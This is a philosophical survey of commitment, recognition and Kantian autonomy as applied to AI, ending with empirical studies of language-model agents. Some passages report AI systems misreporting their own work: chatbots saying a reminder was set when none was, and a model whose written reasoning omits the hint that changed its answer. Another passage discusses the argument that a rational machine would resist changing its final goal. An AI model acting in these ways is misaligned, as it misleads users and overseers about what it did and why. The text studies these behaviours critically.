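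Brandom's own version can be illustrated by a promise to drive a friend to the airport tomorrow morning. Only I can decide whether to make the promise, but I don't decide what it commits me to. If I turn up at three in the afternoon and say that I count this as morning, my friend can tell me that I have broken my promise. If I also had authority over the promise's content, anything I thought kept it would keep it, and I would not have bound myself to anything. My friend's authority is also limited, so he can't claim that I promised to pay for his flight. If we honestly disagree about what the promise covered, we have to argue it out, and neither of us can settle the matter alone.

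This is a good answer to the worry about dropping a law at will, at least for promises. It protects my commitments from my own whims, but not from whims I share with my friend, since the two of us can simply agree that the afternoon will do. For Kant, no number of people could repeal the law against lying in this way. Russon, in *Desire, Recognition, and Freedom in Brandom, A Spirit of Trust*, finds Brandom's analysis of recognition compelling but objects that Brandom underrates what Hegel calls the freedom of self-consciousness, and with it the place of reason in the experience of being an agent.

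### Keeping score

Brandom calls our everyday practice of holding one another to what we say "scorekeeping". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) defines it as speakers recording and updating each other's commitments and entitlements. Each speaker keeps score from her own point of view, and the scores may differ.

Suppose a neighbour tells me that the bridge is closed. He has committed himself to that claim and given me permission to rely on it and take the other road. If I ask how he knows, he has to show that he was entitled to say it, perhaps because he saw the barrier. If he made it up, he is still committed to the claim but isn't entitled to it. In the draft chapter, Brandom finds three such responsibilities already in Kant: to accept what follows from one's commitments, to have reasons for them, and to give up those that conflict. Because of the third, my neighbour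 can't also say that he will drive over the bridge at six.

His authority and his responsibility therefore come together. Others may act on what he says, and in return he has to answer for it.

### A tower promised for noon

Suppose the engineers connect the example agent to a language model, so it can write messages and read replies. At nine o'clock it tells a technician it will have a three-block tower ready by noon. She needs a tower for a photograph and, relying on the message, sends the laboratory's other arm away for repair. On her score, the agent is now committed to building the tower. She could have challenged its entitlement to that commitment straight away, since it manages a two-block tower only half the time.

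At noon three blocks are lying in a row, and the technician asks where the tower is. The agent replies that its camera classifies three blocks in a row as a tower. On Brandom's account this defence fails, because the agent could choose whether to promise a tower but not what counts as one. If the laboratory's task sheet did define a row as a tower, however, the technician would have to accept the row. She also can't now insist on four blocks. If the agent has no such defence, it has to admit the failure or give an excuse, such as a cracked gripper. She may then reasonably trust its next promise a little less.

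| Stage | What the agent must be able to do | What others must do |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | Understand what would count as keeping it, and remember it until noon | Take it as a promise and rely on it |
| The morning's work | Turn down sampled goals that would prevent the tower | Leave the agent free to keep its word |
| The challenge | Treat the question as a demand for reasons | Ask for reasons before resetting the program |
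| The dispute over "tower" | Argue, accept a good argument, and object if the technician changes the terms | Give its objections weight and accept correction from it |
| Afterwards | Let the failure affect what it promises next | Trust it less, and more again once it has earned it |

None of these conditions concerns who thought of the tower, so the agent would be just as committed if it had agreed to a request from the technician. It is also answerable to her throughout. For Hegel, being answerable to others is part of being free, though someone who defines autonomy as being under nobody's revocable authority might see it as a restriction.

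### Samuel's objection to Korsgaard

If the agent can owe anybody a tower, it owes one to the technician. Samuel thinks Korsgaard has trouble explaining duties owed to a particular person. Suppose I promise myself to smile at strangers more often. My promise concerns the woman walking past, but I don't owe her a smile, and I don't wrong her by withholding it. Samuel worries that on Korsgaard's view all my duties to other people are like this, because their force ultimately comes from my need to constitute myself as an agent. He cites another critic, Tarasenko-Struc, who argues that for Korsgaard other people can obligate me only because I give them that authority.

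Korsgaard says that reasons are public and that we respond to one another's calls, but Samuel objects that she still works from the inside out, because her agent first stands in a reflective relation to herself and then extends it to any others she meets. He follows Fichte and Hegel in working from the outside in. On their view, I learn to question my own judgments only when someone whose judgment I respect disagrees with me. If a machine for detecting holy objects buzzes at a saucer I think is ordinary, I conclude that the machine is faulty, but if a person I trust about such things handles the saucer with reverence, I have to wonder whether I have missed something. That person must also recognise me as someone who judges, and we must both be aware that the recognition is mutual. It would not be enough for us to be like two friends who each catch sight of the other in a window without realising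 that they have been seen.

Constitutivists can reply that an individual's autonomy consists in her own capacities to step back from her impulses and act on reasons. Because these capacities are hers, the norms that come with them aren't imposed from outside. She also can't drop those norms at will, because no agent can change what it takes to be an agent. If this works, she doesn't need anyone else to keep the law binding.

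The reply seems right about agency. A child may need other people to become an agent, but she can later act without them, just as she can swim alone once someone has taught her. A shipwrecked sailor can resolve to ration her water and then let herself down, with nobody there to hold her to it. Samuel is right that even a hermit understands himself through ideas he got from society, but this shows only where he got them. The reply is much less helpful about what we owe to each other, because a capacity of mine doesn't explain why you are the one I wrong. Samuel says he hasn't conclusively shown that Korsgaard faces this problem or that she couldn't solve it.

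### Whether language models can hold commitments

Chatbots in ordinary use make many promises like the agent's promise about the tower. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied chatbots that say things like "I will remind you tomorrow" although they won't run again until the user writes. They define a commitment as a kind of debt, in which a debtor owes a creditor some action within a certain time once a condition holds, unless released. A commitment is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or its runtime (the system that decides when it runs) could carry it out. They also counted two other failures: promising something feasible without calling the tool that would do it, and reporting a reminder as set when there was none.

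Four fairly small open-weight models received 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent. With no tools and no information about when they would run again, they failed in 45.9 per cent of their replies. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4 per cent, though it also judged the replies, including its own. Telling the smaller models what their runtime could do nearly halved their failures when the request was impossible, but made no difference when they had a scheduler and only needed to use it.

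Engineers can therefore give a model memory and scheduling, but the model may still not use them. The results don't establish that a model can owe anybody anything, because Tang and colleagues define the chatbot as the debtor. They don't establish that it can't, either, because someone who promises to lend money he doesn't have has still made a promise.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that a language model can come to undertake commitments merely by becoming more capable. He argues that when people talk to a model, they do all the scorekeeping. They alone enforce correctness and bear responsibility, and the model's output has no standing until somebody takes it up. To undertake a commitment, a speaker has to belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction them, and in which they bear the consequences of losing their entitlements. Fenoglio calls this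 criterion positional rather than behavioural, so no benchmark could show that a model meets it.

This would leave models with considerable authority and no matching responsibility. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes how readers go on to reason from a claim stated more strongly than the evidence allows, while nobody ever holds its source to account. A person who repeatedly overstated her claims would lose credibility.

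It is hard to say what would count as a sanction against a model. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses the argument that something can make assertions only if its interlocutors can sanction it, and the example of a thermometer with a button that people press when the reading is wrong. Pressing the button may be useful, but it hardly seems to hold the thermometer accountable. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer looks similar, since it may change a later version of the model but doesn't deprive the present one of anything it evidently cares about. It is also hard to say whom to sanction, because thousands of copies may run from the same trained network, and the one that the technician questions at noon may have no record of what another copy told her at nine.

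However, people have already extended normative statuses to companies, which make contracts and pay fines although they have no feelings. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests that one could abstract from the human features of assertion until the notion fits machines. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) replies to the objection that models can't decide or believe anything. Even if we call their output "quasi-assertion", it doesn't follow that this is an inhuman form of communication. The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because a company's directors can be made to explain why it broke a contract, whereas an AI agent would have to explain itself.

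Some critics will say that a model has only dispositions, whereas a speaker follows norms. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* suggests that the norms speakers follow within a practice may look like dispositions from outside it. If so, an outside observer could also say that people have only dispositions, though Brandom is wary of reducing norms to anything natural.

Fenoglio's criterion also leaves some room for machines. If no behaviour could earn a system its position, the obstacle lies partly in how people treat the system, and people can change that. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position, so his description of the asymmetry as "structural rather than empirical" is too strong. Such an institution would need a lasting record that ties each promise to one debtor, something the debtor stands to lose, and a way for the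 debtor to contest a charge of breaking a promise.

### Can recognition be mistaken?

Slaveholding societies refused to recognise enslaved people as persons with authority of their own, and we don't want to say that they were right just because everyone whose recognition counted there agreed. But if commitments depend on recognition, it may seem that a community can't be wrong about who has them.

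Brandom holds that attitudes are enough to create statuses when recognition is mutual. But he denies that this gives attitudes total authority, since they must in turn be judged against the statuses they create. He likes Hegel's remark that no man is a hero to his valet, because the valet is a valet. The valet sees his master's moods and motives but misses that the master did what he was committed to do. So an individual can overlook a status that is really there, though it is harder to explain how a whole society can.

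Brandom's pairing of authority with responsibility offers the best explanation. Slaveholders relied on enslaved people's word and punished them for breaking it, and so treated them as responsible, but denied them any authority to make claims in return. A critic can therefore find a fault in the slaveholders' own practice. Yet slavery would have been no better if the owners had been consistent and treated people exactly like cattle. The wrong must therefore have depended partly on enslaved people's capacities to act and suffer, which nobody had conferred on them. Samuel, who thinks our duties take shape in actual forms of social life, accepts that people who find their society oppressive will be uneasy with the apparent conservatism of his view.

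The opposite mistake is to treat something as a participant when it can't take part. In one of Samuel's examples, a man wanders into a courtroom, reaches the stand and begins to relate events that bear on the case. He isn't a witness, because no attorney has called him and the judge and jury don't recognise him as one. The court could make him a witness by calling him. It could also call a parrot and record its squawks, but the parrot still couldn't understand a question. Recognition has to be mutual, so people can be wrong about whether the other party recognises them in return.

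A laboratory might likewise announce that from Monday the example agent's promises will count. If the agent couldn't tell a challenge from any other text it had to continue, the staff would be attributing commitments to something that couldn't undertake them. But if it could do everything in the middle column of the table, and the staff restarted it whenever it objected, it would still have no commitments on Brandom's account, because nobody recognised it. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to think that recognition is partly a response to something the agent already has.

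## Could a machine have Kant's autonomy? The arguments since 2018

If recognizing an agent means responding to something it already has, then on Kant's account that would be a will that is a law to itself. Since 2018, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether a machine could have such a will. They often talk past each other because some focus on where a machine's goals come from, and others on freedom, feeling or the form of its reasons.

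### Why changing a final goal seems irrational

Many writers on the long-term risks of AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, think a rational machine would never change its final goal, the one for whose sake it pursues all the others. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls their reasoning the "finality argument" and tries to refute it. It goes like this:

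1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal, because without one it would have no ground for doing one thing instead of another.
2. It judges every action by how well the action serves that goal.
3. Changing the goal is itself an action, and afterwards the agent would no longer work towards the old goal.
4. So by the old goal's lights the change is a mistake, and a rational agent won't make it.

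The example agent can't reason this way, because it can't consider replacing its sampling formula. Suppose engineers let it switch to a reward for novelty, and added a planner that compared the two formulas by expected learning progress. If the planner predicted a total progress of 0.20 over the next stretch with the old formula and 0.05 with the new one, the agent would keep the old one, even if novelty were better in every other way, because the planner scores only learning progress.

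Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose final goal is to make paper clips. It becomes far more intelligent than people and turns everything into paper clips. He thinks almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) traces this view to Hume and contrasts it with a Kantian view that the desires of rational beings would converge as they learned more.

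People seem to change their final goals, as when a woman who has devoted her life to a political cause gives it up for her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that she never had a truly final goal, because evolution left human motives muddled. They hold that a properly programmed machine would not have this flaw.

The third premise has exceptions, since a rival might offer the machine a billion paper clips to stop wanting them. The computer scientist Louise Dennis raises a more general difficulty in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis 2020). She points out that a machine can judge actions only by a model of the world, and that a perfect model would have to be as complex as the world. A machine might therefore do something that changed its goal without predicting that it would. Some systems also don't maximise anything, such as a planner that aims to make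 enough paper clips and then stops.

These are good reasons to doubt that a machine's goal must be permanent. But a machine whose goal changed by accident would not have governed itself, just as a man does not govern himself when a blow to the head changes his character.

### How a machine might come to doubt its goal

Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's goal depends on how it understands the world. The machine in Bostrom's example would have to decide whether something still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left and no one to clip it. If it decided that it doesn't, it would stop long before it used up the universe. A technical definition wouldn't settle every question like this, because it would rely on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. We would be just as puzzled if we were told to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped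 from burning things.

Totschnig says that this reinterpretation is already full autonomy for all practical purposes. That seems too generous, because a soldier who has to decide what a garbled order means is still taking orders.

Totschnig's second argument concerns whether the machine would regard its goal as valid:

1. A machine with general intelligence like ours would understand the world, including itself and the nature of goals.
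2. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it.
3. So it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it in light of the values it recognised.
4. The goal its makers gave it might not be one of these.

The third step of this argument doesn't follow from the second, though Totschnig believes the argument is incontrovertible. An anthropologist may know which foods a village forbids, and why the villagers respect the ban, and still eat those foods at home. A machine might likewise know that people ask for a justification of their goals and treat this as a fact about people. Totschnig's argument works only if general intelligence includes *caring* about justification, which a follower of Hume will deny.

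He is right, though, that his opponents can't establish their view by pointing to existing machines. His example in 2020 was a self-driving car, which could learn nothing outside road traffic and so had no occasion to question its purpose. Segerdahl (2022), by contrast, suspects that participants in this debate assume they should project the right human self-image onto future AI, and he wonders whether that is a meaningful aim.

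Totschnig concludes that we don't need to fear a paper-clip machine and that we can't hope to control a machine as intelligent as we are. Both conclusions are too strong if a machine could understand justification without caring about it.

### What survives if Kant meant something else

Totschnig takes his idea of full autonomy from the passage in the *Groundwork* where Kant defines autonomy of the will. He explains giving oneself the law as deciding "what one's goal or principle of action will be". His example is an agent that decides for itself to devote its efforts to knowledge or justice.

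The "or" joins two things that Kant keeps apart, because autonomy in his sense concerns the principle a person acts on, not the goal. The woman who leaves politics for her family has changed her goal, but if she chose each because she enjoyed it most, her principle is the same. A shopkeeper may instead keep his goals but adopt a new principle. For years he gives correct change to keep his customers, and then he comes to see that he could not will a world in which shopkeepers cheat whenever they can. His conduct stays the same, but his will is now autonomous.

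Part of Totschnig's case still holds after this correction. If a rational machine had to judge everything by a fixed final goal, it would do its duty only when duty served that goal, so it could not have Kant's autonomy. Refuting the finality argument removes this obstacle.

Totschnig's argument doesn't show that a machine that revised its goal would be autonomous in Kant's sense. He lists four views about where values come from: the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution and its subjective will. Whichever view is right, he expects a general AI to change its original goal, and he counts the change as full autonomy. Kant would count it as autonomous only if the value came from the agent's own reason and the machine acted on the law because of its form.

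Dennis doubts that full autonomy requires being able to revise a final goal. A machine with the fixed goal of serving humanity might take up and drop many lesser goals, and she sees no obvious reason to call its autonomy weak. Kant would also reject Totschnig's requirement, but for a different reason. He thought a holy will could be fully autonomous even though it cannot act on a maxim that breaks the moral law.

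### Reasons that anyone could act on

Hooker and Kim are closer to Kant, because their account doesn't depend on who chose the goal. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim 2019), they criticise engineers, including Luck and d'Inverno, for confusing autonomy with independence. A child who says that two and two make five, and calls this his autonomous choice, has misunderstood the word. They think the same of a student who says it is ethical to harm the innocent. Their argument has four steps:

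1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. So autonomous actions can't be unethical.

The first step relies on the idea that some behaviour has two explanations. Biology alone explains why a mosquito bites. When a man holds his breath to stop his hiccups, his nerves explain what he does, but so does his thought that it might work. In an earlier version of the paper, Hooker (2018) describes a household robot that hasn't done the dishes. When its owner asks why, it says its joints are rusting and a mechanic told it to keep away from water. If the robot can regularly give reasons like this, Hooker thinks the owner can reasonably treat it as an agent, even if the owner could have predicted everything it did from its program.

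For the third step, Hooker and Kim use a generalisation principle, which requires that an agent's reasons be consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. Lying merely because it is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies. When office workers told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was hiding, their lie passed the test. They wanted to avoid tipping off the police, and the lie would do that even if the police didn't believe it.

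The test is hard to apply to a machine because the result depends on how the machine's rules are written. Suppose a designer wants an ambulance to use its siren on ordinary trips to save time, and writes a separate instruction for each route and hour. Each instruction passes, because it applies so rarely that other drivers would still make way. Hooker and Kim reply that the real reason for using the siren is to save time, and a rule based on that reason fails. They add that a neural network's output causes behaviour but is not a reason for it, so an autonomous machine would also have to produce reasons that could be tested.

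The argument uses "coherent" in two senses. Reasons can be coherent enough to explain an action without passing the generalisation test. Suppose an accountant commits fraud because he needs money and knows that nobody checks the books. His plan would fail if every accountant did the same, but his reasons still fully explain what he did.

Hooker and Kim could insist that the accountant's fraud was mere behaviour, but then it is hard to see how anyone could blame him. Hooker accepted something like this in 2018, when he wrote that ethical theory does better without the notion of responsibility. Kant would have disagreed, since he held even scoundrels responsible.

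The conclusion also gives limited reassurance, because it doesn't rule out harmful robots. If a robot burgles a house, it follows only that the robot wasn't truly autonomous. Hooker and Kim's practical advice, to build machines that test their own plans, could still make burglary less likely.

Their theory does put autonomy in the form of an agent's reasons. They say that a machine could be autonomous without having feelings, whatever its origin, so training would no more disqualify a machine than upbringing disqualifies a person. Kant would also ask whether the machine adopted a plan *because* everyone could act on it, or only discarded the plans that failed a test. That question doesn't arise for the example agent, which doesn't offer its formula as a reason for anything. The formula would easily pass the test, though, since every agent could practise what it is learning fastest.

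### What other people have programmed

Fedotova concludes that a moral machine is impossible on Kant's principles. Her argument in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent* (Fedotova 2023) is roughly this:

1. An autonomous will has the cause of its actions in itself.
2. A machine's "will" is really the will of the people who developed it, and any goals it sets are theirs.
3. So a machine acts heteronomously, and can't act morally.

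Fedotova says that a machine's unexpected behavior is an error for somebody to correct, not a sign of will. Manna and Nath also argued in 2021 that what others have programmed is heteronomous.

The second premise fits a clockwork toy better than a system that learns, because developers often can't say what such a system has learned. Parents also correct their children's unexpected behaviour, and this doesn't show that the children have no will. The larger problem is the inference to heteronomy, because a rule that someone else taught us need not depend on anything we desire.

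If outside influence were enough for heteronomy, people would be heteronomous too. Fedotova raises this problem against Barbara Herman, an American Kant scholar. Herman thinks people need moral training before they can use the categorical imperative, because they must first notice that a situation calls for it. Fedotova objects that the will would then be under outside influence from the start. She thinks people must recognise a moral situation through an awareness that comes from within.

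This answer may save human autonomy, but it weakens her case against machines. If a girl can have such an awareness after years of being told what to do, being told what to do doesn't rule it out. Fedotova also reports Kant's view that God created human beings without being the cause of their actions, so on that view a being with a maker can be free.

Her argument therefore depends on freedom rather than programming. She holds that people belong both to nature and to a world of things in themselves, whereas machines belong only to nature. But on Kant's own view of things in themselves, nobody could know that a machine belongs only to nature.

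Popa argues that the goals of AI systems depend on human goals. This is true of the example agent, and it helps to show who should be held responsible when a machine causes damage. But a nurse's tasks also depend on other people's goals, and she may still carry them out with an autonomous will.

Fedotova discusses a difficulty that Ryan Tonkens raised in 2009 with building a Kantian agent. Such a machine would have to be able to act immorally, but people who want moral machines generally want ones that can't. Tonkens also thought it would be wrong to build a Kantian agent merely as a means to our ends. Fedotova thinks the project would be pointless rather than wrong. Jeffrey White, whom she also discusses, thinks Kantian machines are possible and that we have a duty to create them.

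### Whether practical reason needs feeling

The German philosopher Dieter Schönecker gives two arguments against artificial practical reason in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The first, which he only sketches because he thinks it so obvious, is that morality requires a will independent of natural causes, while the laws of physics determine what computers do. Like Kant's argument about the turnspit, this applies to people too unless something exempts them.

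His second argument is more original:

1. Human beings can know that the moral law binds them only through moral feelings, such as respect for the law.
2. Computers have no feelings.
3. So computers can't know in this way that the moral law binds them, and they are not moral subjects.

Schönecker grants that a computer could probably run a test of universal law. For example, it might check whether a contradiction results from universalizing the maxim of killing oneself once life promises more suffering than pleasure. But just as reciting a confession would not make the computer sorry, running this test would not give it practical reason.

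Other Kant scholars reject the first premise. *Why Kant Is Not a Moral Intuitionist* defends the more usual reading, on which we know through reason that the law is valid, and respect makes us feel its force. On that reading, a machine without feelings might still know the law. Kant also thought the law holds for God, who feels no respect for it because he has no senses or inclinations for it to humble. So respect can't be necessary for practical reason as such, though it may be for beings like us. Schönecker's premise is about the typical human moral subject, so it leaves open what another kind of rational being would need.

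In another chapter of the same book, Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker also deny that robots are rational agents in the practical sense, but they don't base this on feeling. Fedotova reports their observation that we hold sociopaths responsible, who may lack moral feeling, but not small children, who have plenty of emotions. She replies that moral feeling, though not sufficient for moral agency, is necessary because it results from awareness of the moral law. But if moral feeling results from this awareness, its absence is at most evidence that the awareness is missing.

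Schönecker supports the second premise with the knowledge argument, as he explains in *Can practical reason be artificial?*, another version of the paper. In the argument's best-known form, a scientist knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If she does, a complete physical description leaves out what experience is like.

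But a complete physical description of a *brain* leaves this out too, and people have feelings. The knowledge argument therefore undermines one reason for thinking that a suitably organised computer would feel something, but on its own it gives no reason to think that the computer would feel nothing. Schönecker also compares computers that feel to planets that fly, but this will persuade only those who already agree with him.

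The argument from feeling has the advantage that it doesn't depend on who made the machine or chose its goals. If engineers built a robot that felt respect for the moral law, this argument would give no reason to deny it autonomy.

### Whether an optimiser can follow a norm

Sarma (2026, not peer-reviewed) argues that optimisers can't respond to norms. This objection concerns the form of willing, and it has some force. Suppose a robot earns one point for each tower it builds and loses ten for keeping a borrowed block. It will return the block unless keeping it would make at least eleven more towers possible, so "Return what you borrow" binds the robot only conditionally. Engineers could make the penalty so large that the robot always returned the block, but it would still decide by comparing points.

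However, "optimiser" can mean a system that calculates which action scores highest each time it acts, or a system shaped by an optimising process. The objection fits the first much better than the second. Natural selection is a kind of optimising process, and it produced people who sometimes return what they borrow without calculating anything. A trained network might likewise follow a rule without calculating a score.

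Designers can also keep a norm separate from the score. Dennis describes a proposed "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, in which rules based on the laws of war can veto a target that the rest of the system has selected. No score, however high, can override the veto. This still isn't autonomy in Kant's sense, because the governor blocks certain actions without regarding them as wrong.

### Kantian principles without a Kantian agent

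Sanwoolu (2025) wants AI systems to follow Kantian principles without having to be Kantian agents. This avoids most of the dispute, since a machine can apply a test of universal law whether or not it is free or feels respect. Hooker and Kim similarly suggest applying the principles to a machine's designer instead if the machine isn't yet autonomous.

Fedotova opposes even this, because somebody would have to choose the moral principle, and she thinks making that choice would itself be immoral when it determines, for instance, whom a self-driving car should run over. She would have machines obey the law, though she admits that laws differ between countries. But a company that programs its cars only to obey the law has also decided how they will treat people in situations the law doesn't cover.

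If the machine is not an agent, the maxims being tested belong to the people who build and use it. In the ambulance example, the hospital, not the software, would be using sirens to save time on ordinary trips, and it could not excuse itself by saying that the software had passed a test for each route.

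## What tests of language-model agents show about their goals, 2023 to 2026

When a robot arm draws its goals from a list of three, its conduct is easy to trace back to the maxims of its builders and users. Agents built on language models are harder to judge, because they can write down a goal, give reasons for it and comment on how they pursued it. Several experiments since 2023 bear on the conditions that Korsgaard, Velleman and others set for agency, although the researchers were mostly studying other questions.

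### Voyager and goals in words

*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) recommended that autotelic agents state their goals in words. A goal stored as a picture includes details the agent can't change, such as the colour of the sky, whereas "go to the garden" leaves them out. Agents can also recombine words, so one that can pick up an apple can set itself the goal of picking up a carrot.

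*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a game with no set objective, and uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to propose the agent's goals. Before each task, GPT-4 receives a description of the character's surroundings and possessions, a list of past successes and failures, and an overall aim written by the researchers: to "discover as many diverse things as possible". It proposes a task, writes a program to carry it out, and rewrites the program when the game returns an error. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is done. Voyager saves working programs in a library for later use.

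Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's proposals with a random sequence of tasks, the number of items fell by 93 per cent, since some tasks were too hard to attempt out of order. A sequence people wrote in advance also did worse than GPT-4's, because it took no account of the agent's situation. GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game.

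Wang and colleagues also let a person propose the tasks. The person split a complex building into small steps, and Voyager carried them out one by one. This is similar to replacing the example agent's goal sampler with a technician. The 93 per cent figure shows that the choice of tasks greatly affects what an agent achieves, but a well-informed person could presumably have chosen them as well as GPT-4 did.

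### A system of 2025 that sets its own tasks

The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and works in a folder that contains its own source code. Each run has four steps:

1. The user types a request or some feedback, or nothing at all.
2. The model reads its notes from earlier runs and writes a task for itself. If the user made a request, the model may refine or replace it.
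3. It plans, writes code, runs the code and reads the result, and repeats this until it has finished.
4. It saves a summary to a file. The program deletes the rest of the run's record.

The standing instructions tell the model to be curious. It didn't look at the files around it without that encouragement, but when encouraged it often kept rereading the same ones.

The agent did well on the tasks it set itself, but they were dull. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in such models' training text. Sometimes it failed to record that it had finished a task, and then set itself the same task in the next run. When a user asked for more novelty, the agent changed its next task accordingly, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it.

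It also failed to recognise itself. It could find the program that ran "an agent" and work out which request that agent would receive next, but it failed at questions about *itself*, apparently because it didn't connect the code in the folder with its own workings. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, calls the missing knowledge self-location. In a well-known example, the philosopher John Perry notices that somebody in a shop is leaving a trail of sugar, but he has no reason to check his own bag until he realises that he is the one making the mess. On Velleman's theory, such an agent couldn't act from an understanding of what it was doing, however well it understood the program.

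The paper reports observations but no success rates, and the model was small even for 2025. Nobody had trained it to choose tasks, and the researchers expect such training to help.

### Frontier models with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested six of that year's leading models. He told them, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each model did three runs of ten cycles, and in each new cycle it received its last message from the previous one as a note to itself.

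The model gave itself a project in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on itself in four, and philosophised about its own nature in seven. In one project, OpenAI's o3 designed a variation on an algorithm that imitates the scent trails of ants. It wrote code for a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by tracing through the steps. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy every time, and the other three models varied.

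The instructions gave the models some direction by describing them as designed for "continuous exploration" and telling them to choose what to explore. A human operator also answered their questions. All the models ran at low temperatures, which makes it less surprising that some repeated themselves. Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from training data and design rather than from real self-awareness.

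Even so, these choices reveal more about the models than a random draw would, because some models consistently preferred certain tasks. A theory that equates autonomy with authenticity might count those preferences as a sign of autonomy. Kant would not, because a preference for philosophy is still an inclination, and he did not consider acting from inclination autonomous.

### Whether a model's preferences hold together

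Korsgaard thinks an agent must be more than a heap of unrelated impulses. One sign of a heap would be preferences that run in a circle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a flat in New York, and the flat to the kayak. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such circles in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a fall of 10 per cent in global poverty, and made the models choose between pairs of them. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) that best fitted the answers according to this formula:

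probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the flat's average utility is 1, the kayak's is 0, and both utilities have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the flat about 84 per cent of the time.

A model that chose at random would give circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they chose the option they had ranked highest in over 60 per cent of cases. GPT-4o's ranking changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or put long stretches of software code before them.

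In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less stability. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters, and some of their preferences changed considerably when they had to give reasons first.

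These results conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues averaged many answers and then compared whole rankings, while Khan and colleagues tracked how individual answers moved along a scale. An average can stay steady even when individual answers shift. The two groups also asked about different things.

Two studies disagree about whether GPT-4o values human lives differently by country. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from its answers to forced choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked it similar questions on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair of 11 countries. When they removed the midpoint, its answers again ranked lives unequally by country.

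Forcing a model to choose can create the appearance of a preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, offered $3,000 or a car, always chose whichever came first, though it reliably preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. They interpreted this as indifference and averaged the results over both orders. If GPT-4o were indifferent between lives in different countries, this averaging should have produced an even split, but it didn't. Training may have taught the model to give neutral answers, and it may still favour some people over others when it acts. Finding out would require observing what it does.

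Even a consistent ranking would fall well short of what Korsgaard requires. The example agent ranks its three kinds of goal by a single number, learning progress, so its ranking can't contain a circle, yet it has no standpoint from which it chooses. Inconsistency doesn't rule out agency either, since people's survey answers also change with the wording. A more relevant test would be to show a model two of its own conflicting answers. If it gave one up for a reason, and its later answers on related matters changed to fit, it would be treating the conflict as something to correct.

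### Keeping to a goal under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to pressure from competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. As the text got longer, models became more likely to continue patterns already in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

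These agents resemble Korsgaard's woman at the roller coaster in one respect, since they pursue something else while their instructions still state the goal. But an agent that keeps to its goal may do so only because it can still read the instructions. To test this, researchers could delete the instruction halfway through and let the agent rely on its own notes. They could also point out the drift and see whether the agent distinguishes a lapse from a change of plan.

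Like persistence, giving up can be mechanical. Voyager's designers programmed it to drop a task after four rounds of failed code, even if a fifth would have worked.

### Whether models know what they are doing

For an agent to have Velleman's aim of self-understanding, its idea of what it is doing must guide what it does. Some experiments suggest that models have the necessary self-knowledge. Ward describes one in which researchers trained a model to make risky decisions. The model could then describe itself as inclined to risk, although the training examples never mentioned this inclination.

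Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two relevant studies in 2025. In one, on introspection, researchers inserted the pattern of internal activity for a concept into a model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. In the other, researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

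The second result means that a model's written explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. It doesn't prove that the model lacks Velleman's aim, because people also misreport why they acted.

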